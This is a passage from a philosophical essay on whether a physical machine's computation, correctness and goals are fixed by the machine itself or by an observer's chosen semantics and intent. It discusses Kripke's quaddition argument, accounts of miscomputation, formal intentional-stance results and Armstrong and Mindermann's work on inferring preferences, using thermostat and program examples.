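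### Kripke's argument about machines

Turner points out that by running the program, the finder also tests the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. If the output is wrong, the fault may lie in any of them. To test the program alone, she has to assume that the rest of the system works. Saul Kripke argued that what counts as working depends on which function we take a machine to compute.

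Kripke made the argument in lectures in 1984, and *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) sets it out from a transcript of one of them. His target was functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its causal role, much as a step in a program can be the same step on very different hardware. But the part about machines doesn't depend on the part about minds. It also doesn't rely on doubts about how physical states are grouped or what the numerals mean, so it would still apply even if Putnam's rock argument were completely answered.

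Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, explains it with Kripke's "quus" function, or quaddition. If x and y are both less than 57, x quus y is x + y. Otherwise it is 5. Suppose a machine has given the right sum in every test with numbers below 57, and we now enter 68 and 57.

| Inputs | Output | If the machine should add | If the machine should quadd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 30 | 50 | correct | correct |
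| 68 and 57 | 125 | correct | a fault, since the answer is 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 5 | a fault, since the answer is 125 | correct |

An output of 125 rules out quaddition only if the machine was working properly at the time. For a quadding machine, 125 would be a sign of a malfunction.

We could test more numbers, but every machine has a limit. Burgess gives the example of "nultiplication", which matches multiplication for numbers below some N and gives 0 otherwise, where N is larger than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. No machine will ever compute a case in which the two differ. We can't rule out nultiplication by saying that the machine would give the product of any two numbers if it never broke down, because a machine breaks down when it stops doing what it should, and what it should do is in dispute. Burgess considers this the crucial step in the argument. He writes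 that "malfunctioning" is not a physical property of a machine, because a machine malfunctions only relative to a program and to a way of reading the machine as running that program.

Jeff Buechner has reconstructed the argument in more detail from the transcript and from recordings of Kripke's talks. Buechner (2018), in *Two New Philosophical Problems for Robo-Ethics*, takes it in roughly this order:

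1. Any physical computer can break down.
2. A breakdown in a machine that computes one function, F, can be indistinguishable from normal operation in a machine that computes another function, G.
3. So someone has to stipulate which function the machine computes.
4. Apart from that stipulation, there is no fact about which function it computes.

An earlier chapter, Buechner's *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011), describes the circularity behind the third step. We have to idealise a machine's behaviour by setting its breakdowns aside to find out which function it computes. But we already have to know the function to tell which events are breakdowns.

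In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, Buechner (2018) distinguishes weak scepticism, where some evidence could settle the question, from strong scepticism, where none could. He argues that Kripke's problem is not merely the weak kind. He allows that a machine's users can stipulate what it computes, but he doesn't try to say which users are entitled to.

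Ordinary machines raise the same question as the contrived-looking example of quaddition. An eight-bit counter can hold the numbers from 0 to 255. If it adds 200 and 100 and drops the binary digit that doesn't fit, the result is 44, which is 300 − 256. We can call it an adder that goes wrong above 255, or a flawless machine for arithmetic in which 0 follows 255, as one o'clock follows twelve. A computer scientist who commented on Feser's essay concluded that practical machines "all quadd," because every one of them runs out of bits sooner or later.

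### Stabler's normal conditions

Edward Stabler attended one of Kripke's talks and wrote a reply. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that a small and natural addition to the usual account of computation avoids the problem without circularity. Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, quotes his definition. In outline, a physical system computes a function f if two conditions hold:

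- There is a fixed way to read its input states as inputs to f and its output states as values of f.
- The laws of physics guarantee that, in certain circumstances and as long as the system meets conditions N of normal operation for long enough, each input leads to the output that f requires.

Stabler's example is a very simple computer, a wire that carries pulses of voltage from one end to the other, so three pulses in become three pulses out. If n pulses stand for the number n, the wire computes the identity function, which returns whatever number it receives. No real wire will carry pulses forever, but the definition depends only on what the wire would do if it kept operating normally, in which case it would pass on any number of pulses.

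Ramos-Díaz supposes that the wire can pass at most ten pulses and outputs nothing if it receives more. He then introduces "quidentity", which returns small numbers unchanged and returns 0 for the rest. (He has it return only numbers below 10 unchanged, which doesn't quite fit a wire that passes ten pulses, so the cut should come just after 10.)

| Pulses in | Pulses out | Identity | Quidentity |
|---|---|---|---|
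| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | none | 11 | 0 |

We can describe the wire as a poor identity device or an excellent quidentity device. According to Ramos-Díaz, Buechner objects that Stabler assumes the answer by using the word "normal". In a quidentity device, stopping after ten pulses is part of normal operation, and an eleventh pulse would be a sign of damage. So "if the wire went on operating normally, it would compute identity" only means "if the wire went on computing identity, it would compute identity". Ramos-Díaz adds that "normal" has two senses. A wire behaves normally in the mathematical sense when its output is the correct value of the function, and in the physical sense when it does what the laws of physics lead us to expect, such as melting when it is too hot.

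Stabler's best reply is to write out N without using the word "normal". Suppose the wire stops after ten pulses because each pulse warms it, and the heat then opens a joint. N could require that the copper is unbroken, that the wire stays below 60 °C, and that nobody applies a voltage from outside. This list doesn't mention any function, so it doesn't seem circular. Under these conditions an eleventh and a twelfth pulse would get through, so the laws of physics do guarantee identity.

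But someone who favours quidentity can also write a list of conditions, leaving out only the limit on temperature. Under her conditions the joint opens after ten pulses, and the laws of physics guarantee quidentity. Her list doesn't mention a function either. Another reader of Feser's essay pointed out that a fuse is designed to break its own circuit, so overheating isn't necessarily a fault, though we may feel that it obviously is.

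So I think each side is right about something different, or at least that is how the wire makes it look.

Stabler can say without circularity that the wire computes identity under one list of conditions. Burgess allows something similar when he says that "malfunctioning as an implementation of program T" arguably describes a physical property. But Buechner can say that nothing in the wire makes Stabler's list the right one. Neither list gives us a reason to drop the words "under these conditions" and speak of "the function that the wire computes".

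### Looking inside

Several of Feser's readers objected that an engineer could open the machine. This objection is stronger than it may seem, because a machine that quadds needs some part that responds when a number reaches 57, and an ordinary adder has no such part. It adds 68 and 57 column by column, just as it adds 20 and 30. Anyone who insists that the adder is really a quadder has to say that it breaks down whenever a number reaches 57, although nothing in it bends, melts or otherwise changes at that point.

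Defenders of Kripke can reply that engineers already recognise faults of this kind. Piccinini, in *The Importance of Miscomputation*, mentions that Intel recalled its Pentium processor because of a bug in the unit that handled decimal arithmetic. The bug was in the design, so a chip could have it even if every part worked as designed. Someone who examined the chip's circuits could predict all its answers, but would need a standard other than the chip itself to know which were wrong.

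The inspection shows that, within the machine's range, the parts carry out the steps of addition and not those of quaddition. This counts against Buechner's fourth step, if it means that there is no fact even about which steps the parts carry out. But the inspection doesn't show that the machine ought to add. Beyond the machine's range there are no steps to inspect, so whether it is "really" an adder for numbers it could never hold depends on how we choose to extend the description.

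Some philosophers would extend it in the simplest way. Burgess reports that Kripke considered this and replied that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that a human measure would itself need interpreting. Program length is one measure, but it depends on the reference machine, and quaddition would be the simpler function on a machine that had it built in. Followers of David Lewis say that some distinctions are natural regardless of what we think of them, so addition might be the more natural function. Burgess's only response is an "incredulous stare", and he wonders whether Kripke would have had a better response.

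Natural selection doesn't obviously help either. According to Feser, Buechner argues that for any program evolution might have given us, there is another with the same survival value. An animal that quadded with a threshold of a billion would have done just as well as one that added, if its ancestors never had to count that far.

For most machines, we can ask the designer what the machine was supposed to do. Kripke thought that we overlook the problem because we rarely deal with a computer that "just fell from the sky". Ramos-Díaz notes a possible regress, since the same argument applies to the designer's intentions if her mind is also a physical system. He concludes that minds can't be wholly physical. We can use the designer's answer without settling that question. If she tells us that the machine should add, we have as good a reason to believe her as we have for most beliefs about what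 people mean.

The argument is also weaker for small devices. Ramos-Díaz bases it partly on the fact that machines are finite while functions such as addition are not. But a gate with two inputs has only four combinations, and someone who has tested them all has no others to guess at. The part of the argument about correctness still applies to a machine of any size, since she may still wonder whether a different output next year would be a fault.

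### A machine that fails and a program that does as written

Philosophers say a system miscomputes when it fails to compute what it should. Piccinini thinks any adequate account of physical computation has to explain miscomputation, just as a theory of representation has to explain misrepresentation. Four possible runs of the program on the slip show why we need more than one standard to explain miscomputation.

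| Inputs | What happens | By the language's rules | By the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 18 | outputs 6 | correct | correct |
| 12 and 18 | a faulty circuit makes the remainder of 18 ÷ 12 come out as 4, and the program outputs 4 | wrong | wrong |
| 12 and 0 | stops with an error | correct | wrong, since the answer is 12 |
| 12 and 0 | a faulty circuit returns 12 as the remainder instead of an error, and the program outputs 12 | wrong | correct |

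If the machine ought to follow the language's rules, the finder can tell from those rules and the program's text that an output of 4 is a failure. The machine also follows the rules when it stops at 12 ÷ 0, so she needs a specification to call that stop a failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar distinction by the philosopher William Duncan. He treats a program as itself a specification for the machine, so a machine malfunctions when it departs from its program. A bug, in contrast, is a program's departure from its own specification.

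In the last run, the hardware breaks the rules of the language, but the user still gets the right answer. So a run can satisfy either the semantics or the specification without satisfying the other. Someone who says the program has a bug is relying on an intent that comes from the specification, not the semantics.

Piccinini argues that accounts of computation without such a standard can't explain miscomputation. On the simple mapping account, some mapping will fit whatever a machine does, so the machine always performs some computation correctly. Stricter conditions on the mapping don't solve this by themselves. A chip with a faulty circuit may satisfy all of Chalmers's conditions for some automaton other than the one the engineer designed, and the conditions don't determine which of the two the chip was supposed to implement.

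He also denies that we can explain miscomputation as misrepresentation. If someone types the wrong hours into a payroll program, it may multiply correctly and still give a false result. A miscomputation can also give a true result. Suppose that, with inputs 12 and 18, a fault makes the first remainder 6 instead of 12. The program then sets a to 18 and b to 6, gets a remainder of 0, and outputs 6. This is the right answer, so anyone who checked only the output would miss the fault.

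### Whether anything miscomputes

In his book on physical computation, Piccinini lists five standards by which a computation can go wrong. *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* (Dewhurst, 2020) goes through the list and rejects all five. The examples in this table are new.

| What the computation is wrong relative to | Example |
|---|---|
| The designer's intentions | An engineer's drawing of a division circuit contains a mistake |
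| The designer's blueprint | The factory leaves out a connection that is in the drawing |
| What the factory actually built | A sound circuit wears out |
| Correct programming | The programmer forgets to deal with 0 |
| Correct use | The user enters 0 although the manual forbids it |

The crash on 12 and 0 could belong in either of the last two rows, depending on what the manual says.

Dewhurst thinks a worn-out circuit is the only one of these cases in which the machine itself goes wrong. In the others, the fault lies with a designer, a manufacturer, a programmer or a user, and the machine does what its structure and instructions require. He then argues that even worn-out hardware doesn't miscompute. If a machine catches fire, it has stopped computing. If a gate that used to compute AND becomes too sensitive and computes OR instead, it has malfunctioned as a component, but in Dewhurst's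 view it still computes correctly, because it follows the rule in its new structure.

Turner used nearly the same reasoning for the opposite purpose, to show that the standard must come from somewhere other than the machine. Dewhurst accepts that the machine's structure sets the rule for what it computes, and therefore that the machine can't compute wrongly.

Dewhurst's view is more plausible for lasting changes, like the gate's, than for brief ones. Suppose a stray particle disrupts the gate for a millionth of a second, causing one odd output. Dewhurst could say that the gate briefly followed a different rule. But if a rule can last for a single output, saying that the gate followed one tells us little more than what the gate did. If a rule has to last longer, the odd output departed from the gate's rule, so the gate miscomputed.

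Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, keeps the concept by separating what a system computes from what it ought to compute. A system miscomputes only if it computes something and violates a norm in doing so, so a device with a dead battery isn't miscomputing. Explaining a miscomputation therefore requires identifying what the faulty system computes, which Tucker thinks is hard to do on Piccinini's account. On Tucker's account, a system's internal organisation determines what it computes, while the norms depend on things outside it, such as its history or its designer's intentions, so the oversensitive gate computes OR even though it ought to compute AND.

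Dewhurst is willing to describe the cases this way, as long as we reserve the word "computation" for what the system actually does. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to use that word. Both philosophers can say that the gate's structure now makes it an OR gate and that somebody needed an AND gate, though neither learns the second fact from the gate itself.

Different people may also hold the same machine to different standards. Dewhurst gives the example of a computer that sends copies of a virus to everyone its owner knows. The computer is malfunctioning relative to its owner's wishes but working perfectly relative to the wishes of whoever wrote the virus.

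Intentions can't set just any standard, though. As Tucker describes Piccinini's position, people can give a device the function of computing something only if that device, or a properly working device of the same kind, can compute it. A rock can't have the function of computing a payroll, even if someone wants it to. A broken calculator still has the function of adding, because working calculators of the same model can add.

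## Inferring goals from behaviour alone

The finder of the box could ignore its program and watch what the box does. We often work out what an animal wants this way, without reading any program in its brain. If this also worked for machines, she might discover the box's own goal, as distinct from its designer's intent, without choosing a language or a specification.

In the best-known account of how people infer goals from behaviour, the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three stances towards a system. From the physical stance, we predict its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we predict that it will work as designed. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do whatever its beliefs and desires give it reason to do. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, summarise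 his proposal as saying that we should treat something as an agent if the intentional stance gives us better predictions than the physical stance does.

### Three readings of a thermostat

Suppose the box controls a heater in a room that starts at 17, 19, 21 or 23 degrees. At each step, the box either runs the heater, which raises the temperature by two degrees, or leaves it off, which lets the temperature fall by two.

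| Temperature | What the box does | Distance from 20 afterwards | Distance if it had done the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | heats | 1 | 5 |
| 19 | heats | 1 | 3 |
| 21 | stays off | 1 | 3 |
| 23 | stays off | 1 | 5 |

At least three descriptions fit every row:

- The box is a *seeker*. It wants the room to be close to 20 degrees and always takes the best action for that purpose.
- The box is a *bungler*. It wants the room to be far from 20 degrees and always takes the worst action for that purpose.
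- The box is a *plain device*. It heats below 20 degrees, stays off above 20, and wants nothing.

Let C be minus the distance from 20 degrees. The seeker maximises C. The bungler's goal is to make −C large, but it minimises −C, so it also maximises C. At 19 degrees, for example, heating makes C equal to −1 and staying off makes it −3, so the seeker heats. For the bungler these outcomes are worth 1 and 3, and it picks the lower value, so it heats too.

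The three descriptions give the same predictions at every temperature, so observing the box further can't show which is correct. But the choice between them matters to someone who wants to help the box achieve its goal, because she would insulate the room for a seeker and open the windows in winter for a bungler.

An engineer would probably say that the box minimises an error, meaning the distance from 20. The calculation is the same whether we say the box is trying to reduce this error or trying to increase it and failing. We had a similar choice of labels with the gate that could be read as AND or OR.

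### Reading beliefs into internal states

Biehl and Virgo replace Dennett's test of prediction with a test of consistency. They ask whether we can consistently treat a machine's internal states as beliefs that guide its actions. They rely on more than behaviour, because they assume that we know how the machine works physically.

Their machines have internal states, each with a fixed output. An input moves the machine from one internal state to another, possibly at random. To interpret a machine, we choose a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a type of problem with hidden states of the world, actions that may change them, sensor readings that give evidence about them, and a numerical reward for each combination of hidden state and action. The best policy earns the most reward on average, with later rewards counting for less.

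An *interpretation map* ψ assigns each internal state m a probability distribution ψ(m) over the hidden states. This is what the machine supposedly believes when it is in m. The interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions:

1. The beliefs follow Bayes' rule. Let ω(m) be the machine's output in state m, and let κ(h′, i | h, a) be the probability, according to the chosen problem, that action a in hidden state h leads to hidden state h′ and input i. If input i takes the machine from m to m′, then for every h′,

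   ψ(m′)(h′) = Σₕ κ(h′, i | h, ω(m)) ψ(m)(h) ÷ P(i | m),

   where P(i | m) is the total probability of i given the machine's belief and action.
2. The actions are optimal. If π* is the best policy for the problem, then ω(m) = π*(ψ(m)).

The first condition doesn't apply to inputs that are impossible according to the beliefs attributed to the machine. Biehl and Virgo prove that, for all other inputs, these beliefs change exactly as a standard solution to the problem requires. They call a machine together with such an interpretation an agent.

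The conditions do exclude some interpretations. Suppose a thermostat has two internal states, "cold" and "warm", which only store its latest reading, and we interpret it as believing that the room's temperature never changes and that its sensor is right nine times in ten. If it starts out undecided, a cold reading should make it 90% confident that the room is cold, and a second should raise this to about 98.8%. But its internal state is the same after the second reading as after the first, and one state can't represent two different levels of confidence.

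We could instead say the thermostat believes that its sensor is always right and that the next reading is equally likely to be cold or warm, whatever it does. If it earns a point for heating a cold room or leaving a warm one alone, both conditions hold. They also hold if we swap "cold" and "warm" throughout. The thermostat then believes the room is warm whenever it is actually cold, and wants to heat warm rooms. Biehl and Virgo allow this because they require an agent's beliefs to be consistent but not necessarily correct.

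Every deterministic machine with finitely many inputs has an interpretation that meets both conditions, though their paper doesn't mention this. In that interpretation, the hidden world is an exact copy of the machine's internal state, every input is equally likely, and the reward is 1 for whatever output the machine produces in that state and 0 for any other. The machine then always knows the hidden state and always acts optimally. But a machine that tosses an internal coin at every step to choose its next output has no consistent interpretation, because its two possible next states would have to stand for the same belief, and π* gives only one action for each belief. So the definition does exclude some machines, but whether it excludes a machine has little to do with whether that machine seems to have goals.

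Biehl and Virgo describe their definition as one example of a formal account of agency, and say they chose its assumptions for precision rather than realism. The definition takes the machine's boundary as given and requires exact Bayesian updating, so it doesn't cover anything that reasons approximately.

### Using only outward behaviour

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs but knows nothing about its internal states. They represent these responses with a *transducer*, an object that produces an output, possibly at random, then receives an input and turns into another transducer. The proofs are in their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

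The system's transducer is its policy, π. The theorist imagines connecting it to a *teleo-environment* ε, another transducer, which receives the system's actions and sends back sensor readings. At each step ε also produces a signal that marks success or the lack of it, which the system never sees. Let S(π, ε) be the probability that success occurs at least once. The policy π is optimal for ε if

S(π′, ε) ≤ S(π, ε) for every policy π′.

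The theorist may then attribute ε to the system as a state of mind, regardless of the system's real surroundings. This state describes both the world the system supposedly believes it is in and what it is trying to achieve there.

Every system has at least one such state of mind. If success never occurs in ε, every policy has zero chance of success, so every policy is optimal. To avoid such empty attributions, we could require π to be the only optimal policy for ε. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy meets this requirement for some ε if and only if it is deterministic.

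One half of the proof shows that no random policy can be uniquely optimal. Suppose a device tosses a coin once, then heats for ever or stays off for ever. Its chance of success is the average of the chances of a device that always heats and one that never does. At least one of those two must do at least as well as the average, so the coin-tossing device can't be uniquely optimal. Every random policy is a mixture of other policies in this way.

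For the other half, they construct an environment that tests whether a system follows a given deterministic policy. The environment sends random sensor readings, and success occurs with probability 3/4 at each step as long as the system has followed the policy so far. After one wrong action, success becomes impossible. A system that follows the policy has succeeded with probability 3/4 after one step and 15/16 after two, and the probability approaches 1. A system whose first action is wrong can succeed only at the first step, with probability 3/4. Any other policy risks a wrong action before its first success, so its chance of success is below 1.

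A working thermostat passes this test, and so does one stuck in the off position, given an environment that rewards staying off. McGregor and colleagues call the result a no-go theorem "in a sense", because one might have expected agents' behaviour to have some special feature that an observer could detect.

They also found that the theorist can choose which rule for updating beliefs to attribute to the system. In one of their examples, the first step brings success with probability 0.9 and leads to environment X. Otherwise it leads to environment Y. Action A would bring success in X and action B would bring it in Y, but the system can't tell which environment it is in. Since only one success counts, it should choose B. Two different states of mind could explain this choice. The system might update its beliefs as if it had not yet succeeded, and so treat Y as certain. Or it might use ordinary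 Bayesian updating and think X nine times as likely as Y, but believe it has nothing left to gain in X.

The theorem changes when there are limits on what a system can do. For example, a driver wants to take the second exit of a motorway but has no memory, so every exit looks like the first. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is largest when p = ½. This random policy is uniquely optimal among drivers without memory, though a driver with a memory would succeed every time. But we can no longer update the beliefs we attribute to him using the rule that treats earlier steps as failures.

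McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet account for Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is more useful for some systems than for others. It shows which states of mind are consistent with a system's behaviour, but gives no reason to prefer one over another. It also can't distinguish the belief that a jar holds seven biscuits from the belief that the square of the number of biscuits is 49.

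### Simplicity and the intended reading

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that we can't choose between the readings by taking the simplest. They consider an observer who knows what a person would do in every state, which is her policy π, and wants to learn her preferences. A *reward function* R gives a number to each action in each state. A *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all the person's competence and biases. The observer looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

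Every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces π, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce π. The thermostat's behaviour is therefore compatible even with the goal of winning at chess, if its planner is bad enough at pursuing that goal. A wrong guess can have serious consequences for anyone who acts on it. Drawing on an earlier result, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, some reward function consistent with the evidence makes that person's loss at least half of the worst possible.

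Simplicity does little to exclude far-fetched pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann give three "degenerate" ones that are nearly as simple as any pair can be. The table lists them with the seeker and the bungler.

| Planner | Reward | What the thermostat wants |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | Closeness to 20 | A room near 20 degrees |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | Distance from 20 | A room far from 20 degrees, which it never gets |
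| Follows the rule whatever the reward (degenerate) | 0 for everything | Nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest reward (degenerate) | 1 for following the rule, 0 otherwise | To follow its rule |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward (degenerate) | −1 for following the rule, 0 otherwise | To break its rule, which it never does |

Here the complexity of a planner-reward pair is the length of the shortest program that produces it. From any pair that fits the behaviour π, we can produce π by applying the planner to the reward, which takes only a short extra instruction. So no such pair can be much simpler than π. We can also construct each of the degenerate pairs from π with another short instruction, so none of them is much more complex than π. The degenerate pairs are therefore all close to the minimum complexity for a pair that fits the behaviour.

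The bungler illustrates a separate result, that reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged. If we define the negative of a planner p by (−p)(R) = p(−R), then (−p)(−R) = p(R). The two minus signs add very little to the length of a program, so even if we found the planner and reward function we wanted, a pair with exactly opposite preferences would be about as simple.

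Which pair is simplest again depends on the description language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the intended pair would be the simplest in a language that wrote it as `0` and gave every other pair a very long name, and the invariance theorem doesn't exclude such a language. They therefore limit their results to "reasonable" languages, in which the constructions above add at most c bits, for some c that seems small. This is an assumption about languages, and they say that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

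Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair we would consider correct for a human being is much more complex than the minimum. They argue that it has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, so the correct pair seems to contain choices that the behaviour doesn't determine.

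One weakness of the conjecture is that the intended pair could be complex and still be the simplest way to produce the behaviour. A table of a chess program's moves would be enormous, and "search for a winning line" may be by far the shortest description of them. A pair with no goal would then need a planner that contains the whole search for a win and ignores the reward, and this pair would be slightly longer than the intended one. If people's behaviour comes from goals and characteristic mistakes, the intended pair could be the simplest for them too. Moving the goal into the planner is similar to combining the true laws of physics and the initial state of the universe into a single law that starts from nothing, and few people would take that as a reason to distrust simplicity in physics.

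This objection seems right about the conjecture, but it doesn't make simplicity a reliable test. The intended pair would be simpler by only a few bits, and a small change of language could reverse the order. For instance, a language that described agents as minimising a penalty might make the bungler slightly shorter than the seeker. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the pair with no goal still does well on such measures, as do the other two degenerate pairs if planners have access to the program that computes the reward.

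They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions. Later work has not removed the need for them. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) still lists Occam's razor and Dennett's appeal to usefulness among several outside principles that observers use to narrow down the possible goals.

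Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking inside the agent. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only four tens can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his manner that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation. If we could read her algorithm, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, or that it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half. But this would tell us which goal she has only if variables with names like "chance of winning" meant what they seem to mean. We would therefore have to interpret Alice's symbols, which watching her behaviour was supposed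 to make unnecessary.

### What the observer still has to choose

According to premise 1 of the argument from semantics, a program has behaviour only under a semantics. An observer of the thermostat needs no programming language to record that the heater came on at 19 degrees, but she has to decide what to record. Abel and colleagues argue that a system is an agent only relative to a *reference frame*, which includes a boundary around the system, a set of causal variables, a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones, and a standard for what counts as adapting.

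The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which may count as part of her or as part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing. If we draw a thermostat's boundary around the switch, it acts by closing a circuit. If we include the heater, it acts by giving off warmth. If we include the whole room, the temperature becomes an internal state instead of an input. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019), a study of simulated agents, acknowledges that we can't always draw these borders in advance. It mentions a stricter definition, on which an agent maintains its own causal borders and its actions originate inside it. This definition doesn't refer to anybody's purposes and would suit a living cell, but an ordinary thermostat would probably not qualify, because it does nothing to maintain its casing.

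What counts as an action also depends on the variables we choose. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, we could describe the fall as the wall's action, though most people would say that the ball did it. Abel and colleagues cite work on causal models in which an agent appears under one reasonable choice of variables but not under another. The thermostat adapts if any change of output counts as adapting, but not if only a change in its rule counts. To say that it heats when the room is cold, the observer must first sort a continuous range of temperatures into "cold" and "warm", just as the finder of the box had to sort voltages into symbols.

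*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that judging agency relative to a frame makes it a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. This objection is hasty, because the system still determines the answer once we fix the frame. A device that turns on the heat at 23 degrees isn't keeping the room near 20, whatever we believe. But Abel and colleagues go too far in calling the choice of frame arbitrary, since some frames are far more useful than others for predicting a thermostat's behaviour or repairing it. They have not yet defined a frame mathematically, and they describe their argument as purely philosophical for now.

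The observer must also decide which environments to consider. Suppose somebody connects the thermostat to a cooling unit by mistake. It still switches on at 19 degrees, but now makes a cold room colder. If we count only rooms with heaters, we can say that it seeks 20 degrees. If we also count this room, we have to say either that it seeks 20 degrees but falsely believes it is connected to a heater, or that it never sought 20 degrees. An engineer would ignore the room with the cooling unit because she knows the thermostat was meant for a heater. She would then be relying on the designer's intent to identify the thermostat's own goal.

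## Checking whether the chosen semantics already contains the intent

An engineer who ignores the room with the cooling unit uses the designer's intent to identify the thermostat's goal. Intentions can enter a judgement in several ways, some of them harmless, so this is not necessarily circular. A judgement about a program's purpose is circular if the person making it builds the intent into the semantics and then claims to have found it there.

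### How intentions enter a judgement

Some judgements hold only relative to a convention. The finder of the metal box calls one of its parts an AND gate because she lets a high voltage stand for True. If she let a low voltage stand for True, she would call it an OR gate. But she can't work out from either convention what voltages the part will produce. She has to measure them, and she might have found that the part computes exclusive OR.

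Nobody would reach some other judgements without knowing what someone intended. Suppose the box prints digits that look random. The finder can't identify them until she reads a letter in which the builder says he meant the box to print the digits of π from the thousandth onwards. She looks them up, and they match. She would probably never have thought to compare them with π without the letter, but the letter doesn't make them match. If the builder had wired the box badly, they would not have matched, however sincere he was.

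Intentions can also make a judgement true. Suppose a second box does nothing but ring a bell when someone presses a button, and the finder's family agrees that a ring will mean dinner is ready. In this house, the box is for announcing dinner. If they had agreed that a ring meant a visitor, it would be for announcing visitors. The finder couldn't learn which by taking the box apart. If she argues that the box must be for announcing dinner because a ring means dinner is ready, her argument is circular, since the same agreement established both the meaning and the purpose.

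We can tell these cases apart by imagining that nobody had the intention. The box would still print digits of π if someone had wired it that way by accident, and the gate would have the same table of voltages. But the bell would not announce dinner without the family's agreement.

People who weren't part of an agreement can still discover a purpose that depends on it. A guest who hears the bell and asks about it learns what it is for, and he might have guessed wrong. He assumes that the family had an intent, but he didn't supply it.

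### Three questions about a semantics

The finder can ask three questions to check whether she has put the intent into the semantics herself:

1. Does the judgement change if I change the semantics?
2. Did I fix the semantics before I knew what the judgement would be?
3. What made this semantics the right one?

The program on the slip finds greatest common divisors of positive numbers under either Python's or C's rule for remainders, but it gives the right answer for −6 and 4 only under Python's.

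A change of semantics may also affect only how people describe the machine. Someone who calls the gate an AND gate and someone who calls it an OR gate predict the same voltages, so each can translate what the other says. By contrast, a change of interpreter can alter what the machine does. The text `01` sorts lists under one interpreter and reverses them under another, and no translation removes that difference.

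Asking what came first rules out the claim that `01` sorts lists, much as Copeland's ban on fitting a mapping afterwards rules out Putnam's treatment of the rock. As a strict rule, though, it would also rule out sound codebreaking. Suppose the finder comes across the letters `PHHWPHDWQRRQ`. If she moves each letter back three places, she gets `MEETMEATNOON`. She chose this key only because the result made sense, but she is surely right to trust it. A cipher that moves every letter by the same amount has just 26 keys, so the text has at most 26 readings, out of about 9.5 × 10¹⁶ possible strings of twelve letters. One of those readings is very unlikely to be an English sentence by chance.

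Now suppose she can shift each letter by a different amount. Every string of twelve letters, including `SELLTHEHOUSE`, then has a key that produces it, so whatever message she reads comes from her choice of key. A semantics chosen afterwards can therefore still be good evidence if the chooser had few alternatives.

The most important of the three questions is what made the semantics right. The finder might answer that the author wrote the slip in C, and that a published standard defines what C programs do. Or she might answer that this semantics makes the program do what she thinks it is for, which, unlike the first answer, is circular.

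People can also define a semantics without having any purpose in mind for a particular program. McCusker wanted to teach students about semantics, and his two rules for sums give a value to `(3 + (2 + 1))`. They also give a value to a sum of a thousand numerals that someone will type at random tomorrow, though McCusker had no purpose in mind for that sum.

This may only postpone the problem. A published standard can specify what a numeral stands for, but a machine contains voltages, and something has to make them count as numerals. According to two philosophical arguments, only an observer can do that.

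### Searle on what observers assign

*Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 2002), first given as an address in 1990, starts from Turing's definition of a machine that reads and rewrites 0s and 1s. Someone who opens up a home computer won't find any 0s or 1s, only voltages that people treat as 0s and 1s. Searle points out that nobody thinks of making a carburettor out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect. But another author had seriously written that pigeons trained to peck in the right way could carry out a computation. Searle concludes that being a symbol is not a physical property like mass, and that people assign computations to physical systems rather than discovering them there.

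This argument does not depend on Searle's claim that his wall is running WordStar. He thinks a tighter definition of computation, which might require causal relations among the program's states, could probably exclude the wall, so Chalmers's conditions on implementation don't refute him. Searle even accepts that someone might find a pattern of events in his brain with the same structure as a run of the text editor vi. He denies only that the pattern would be a computation in its own right, just as a natural object shaped like a chair would not function as a chair unless someone used it or regarded it as one.

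Searle makes an exception for people. Someone who does long division by hand consciously follows rules, and her following them explains what she writes down, whatever any observer thinks. He thinks a machine only behaves as if it were following rules.

A standard reply is to break the machine's task into steps so simple that they require no understanding. A computer can multiply 6 by 8 by adding 6 to itself seven times, and it can do the additions in binary just by changing 0s to 1s and back. Searle answers that even at this level, someone has to interpret the machine's states as 0s and 1s. For an ordinary computer, the user does this. A brain has no user, so he thinks the statement "the brain is a digital computer" has no clear sense and isn't even false.

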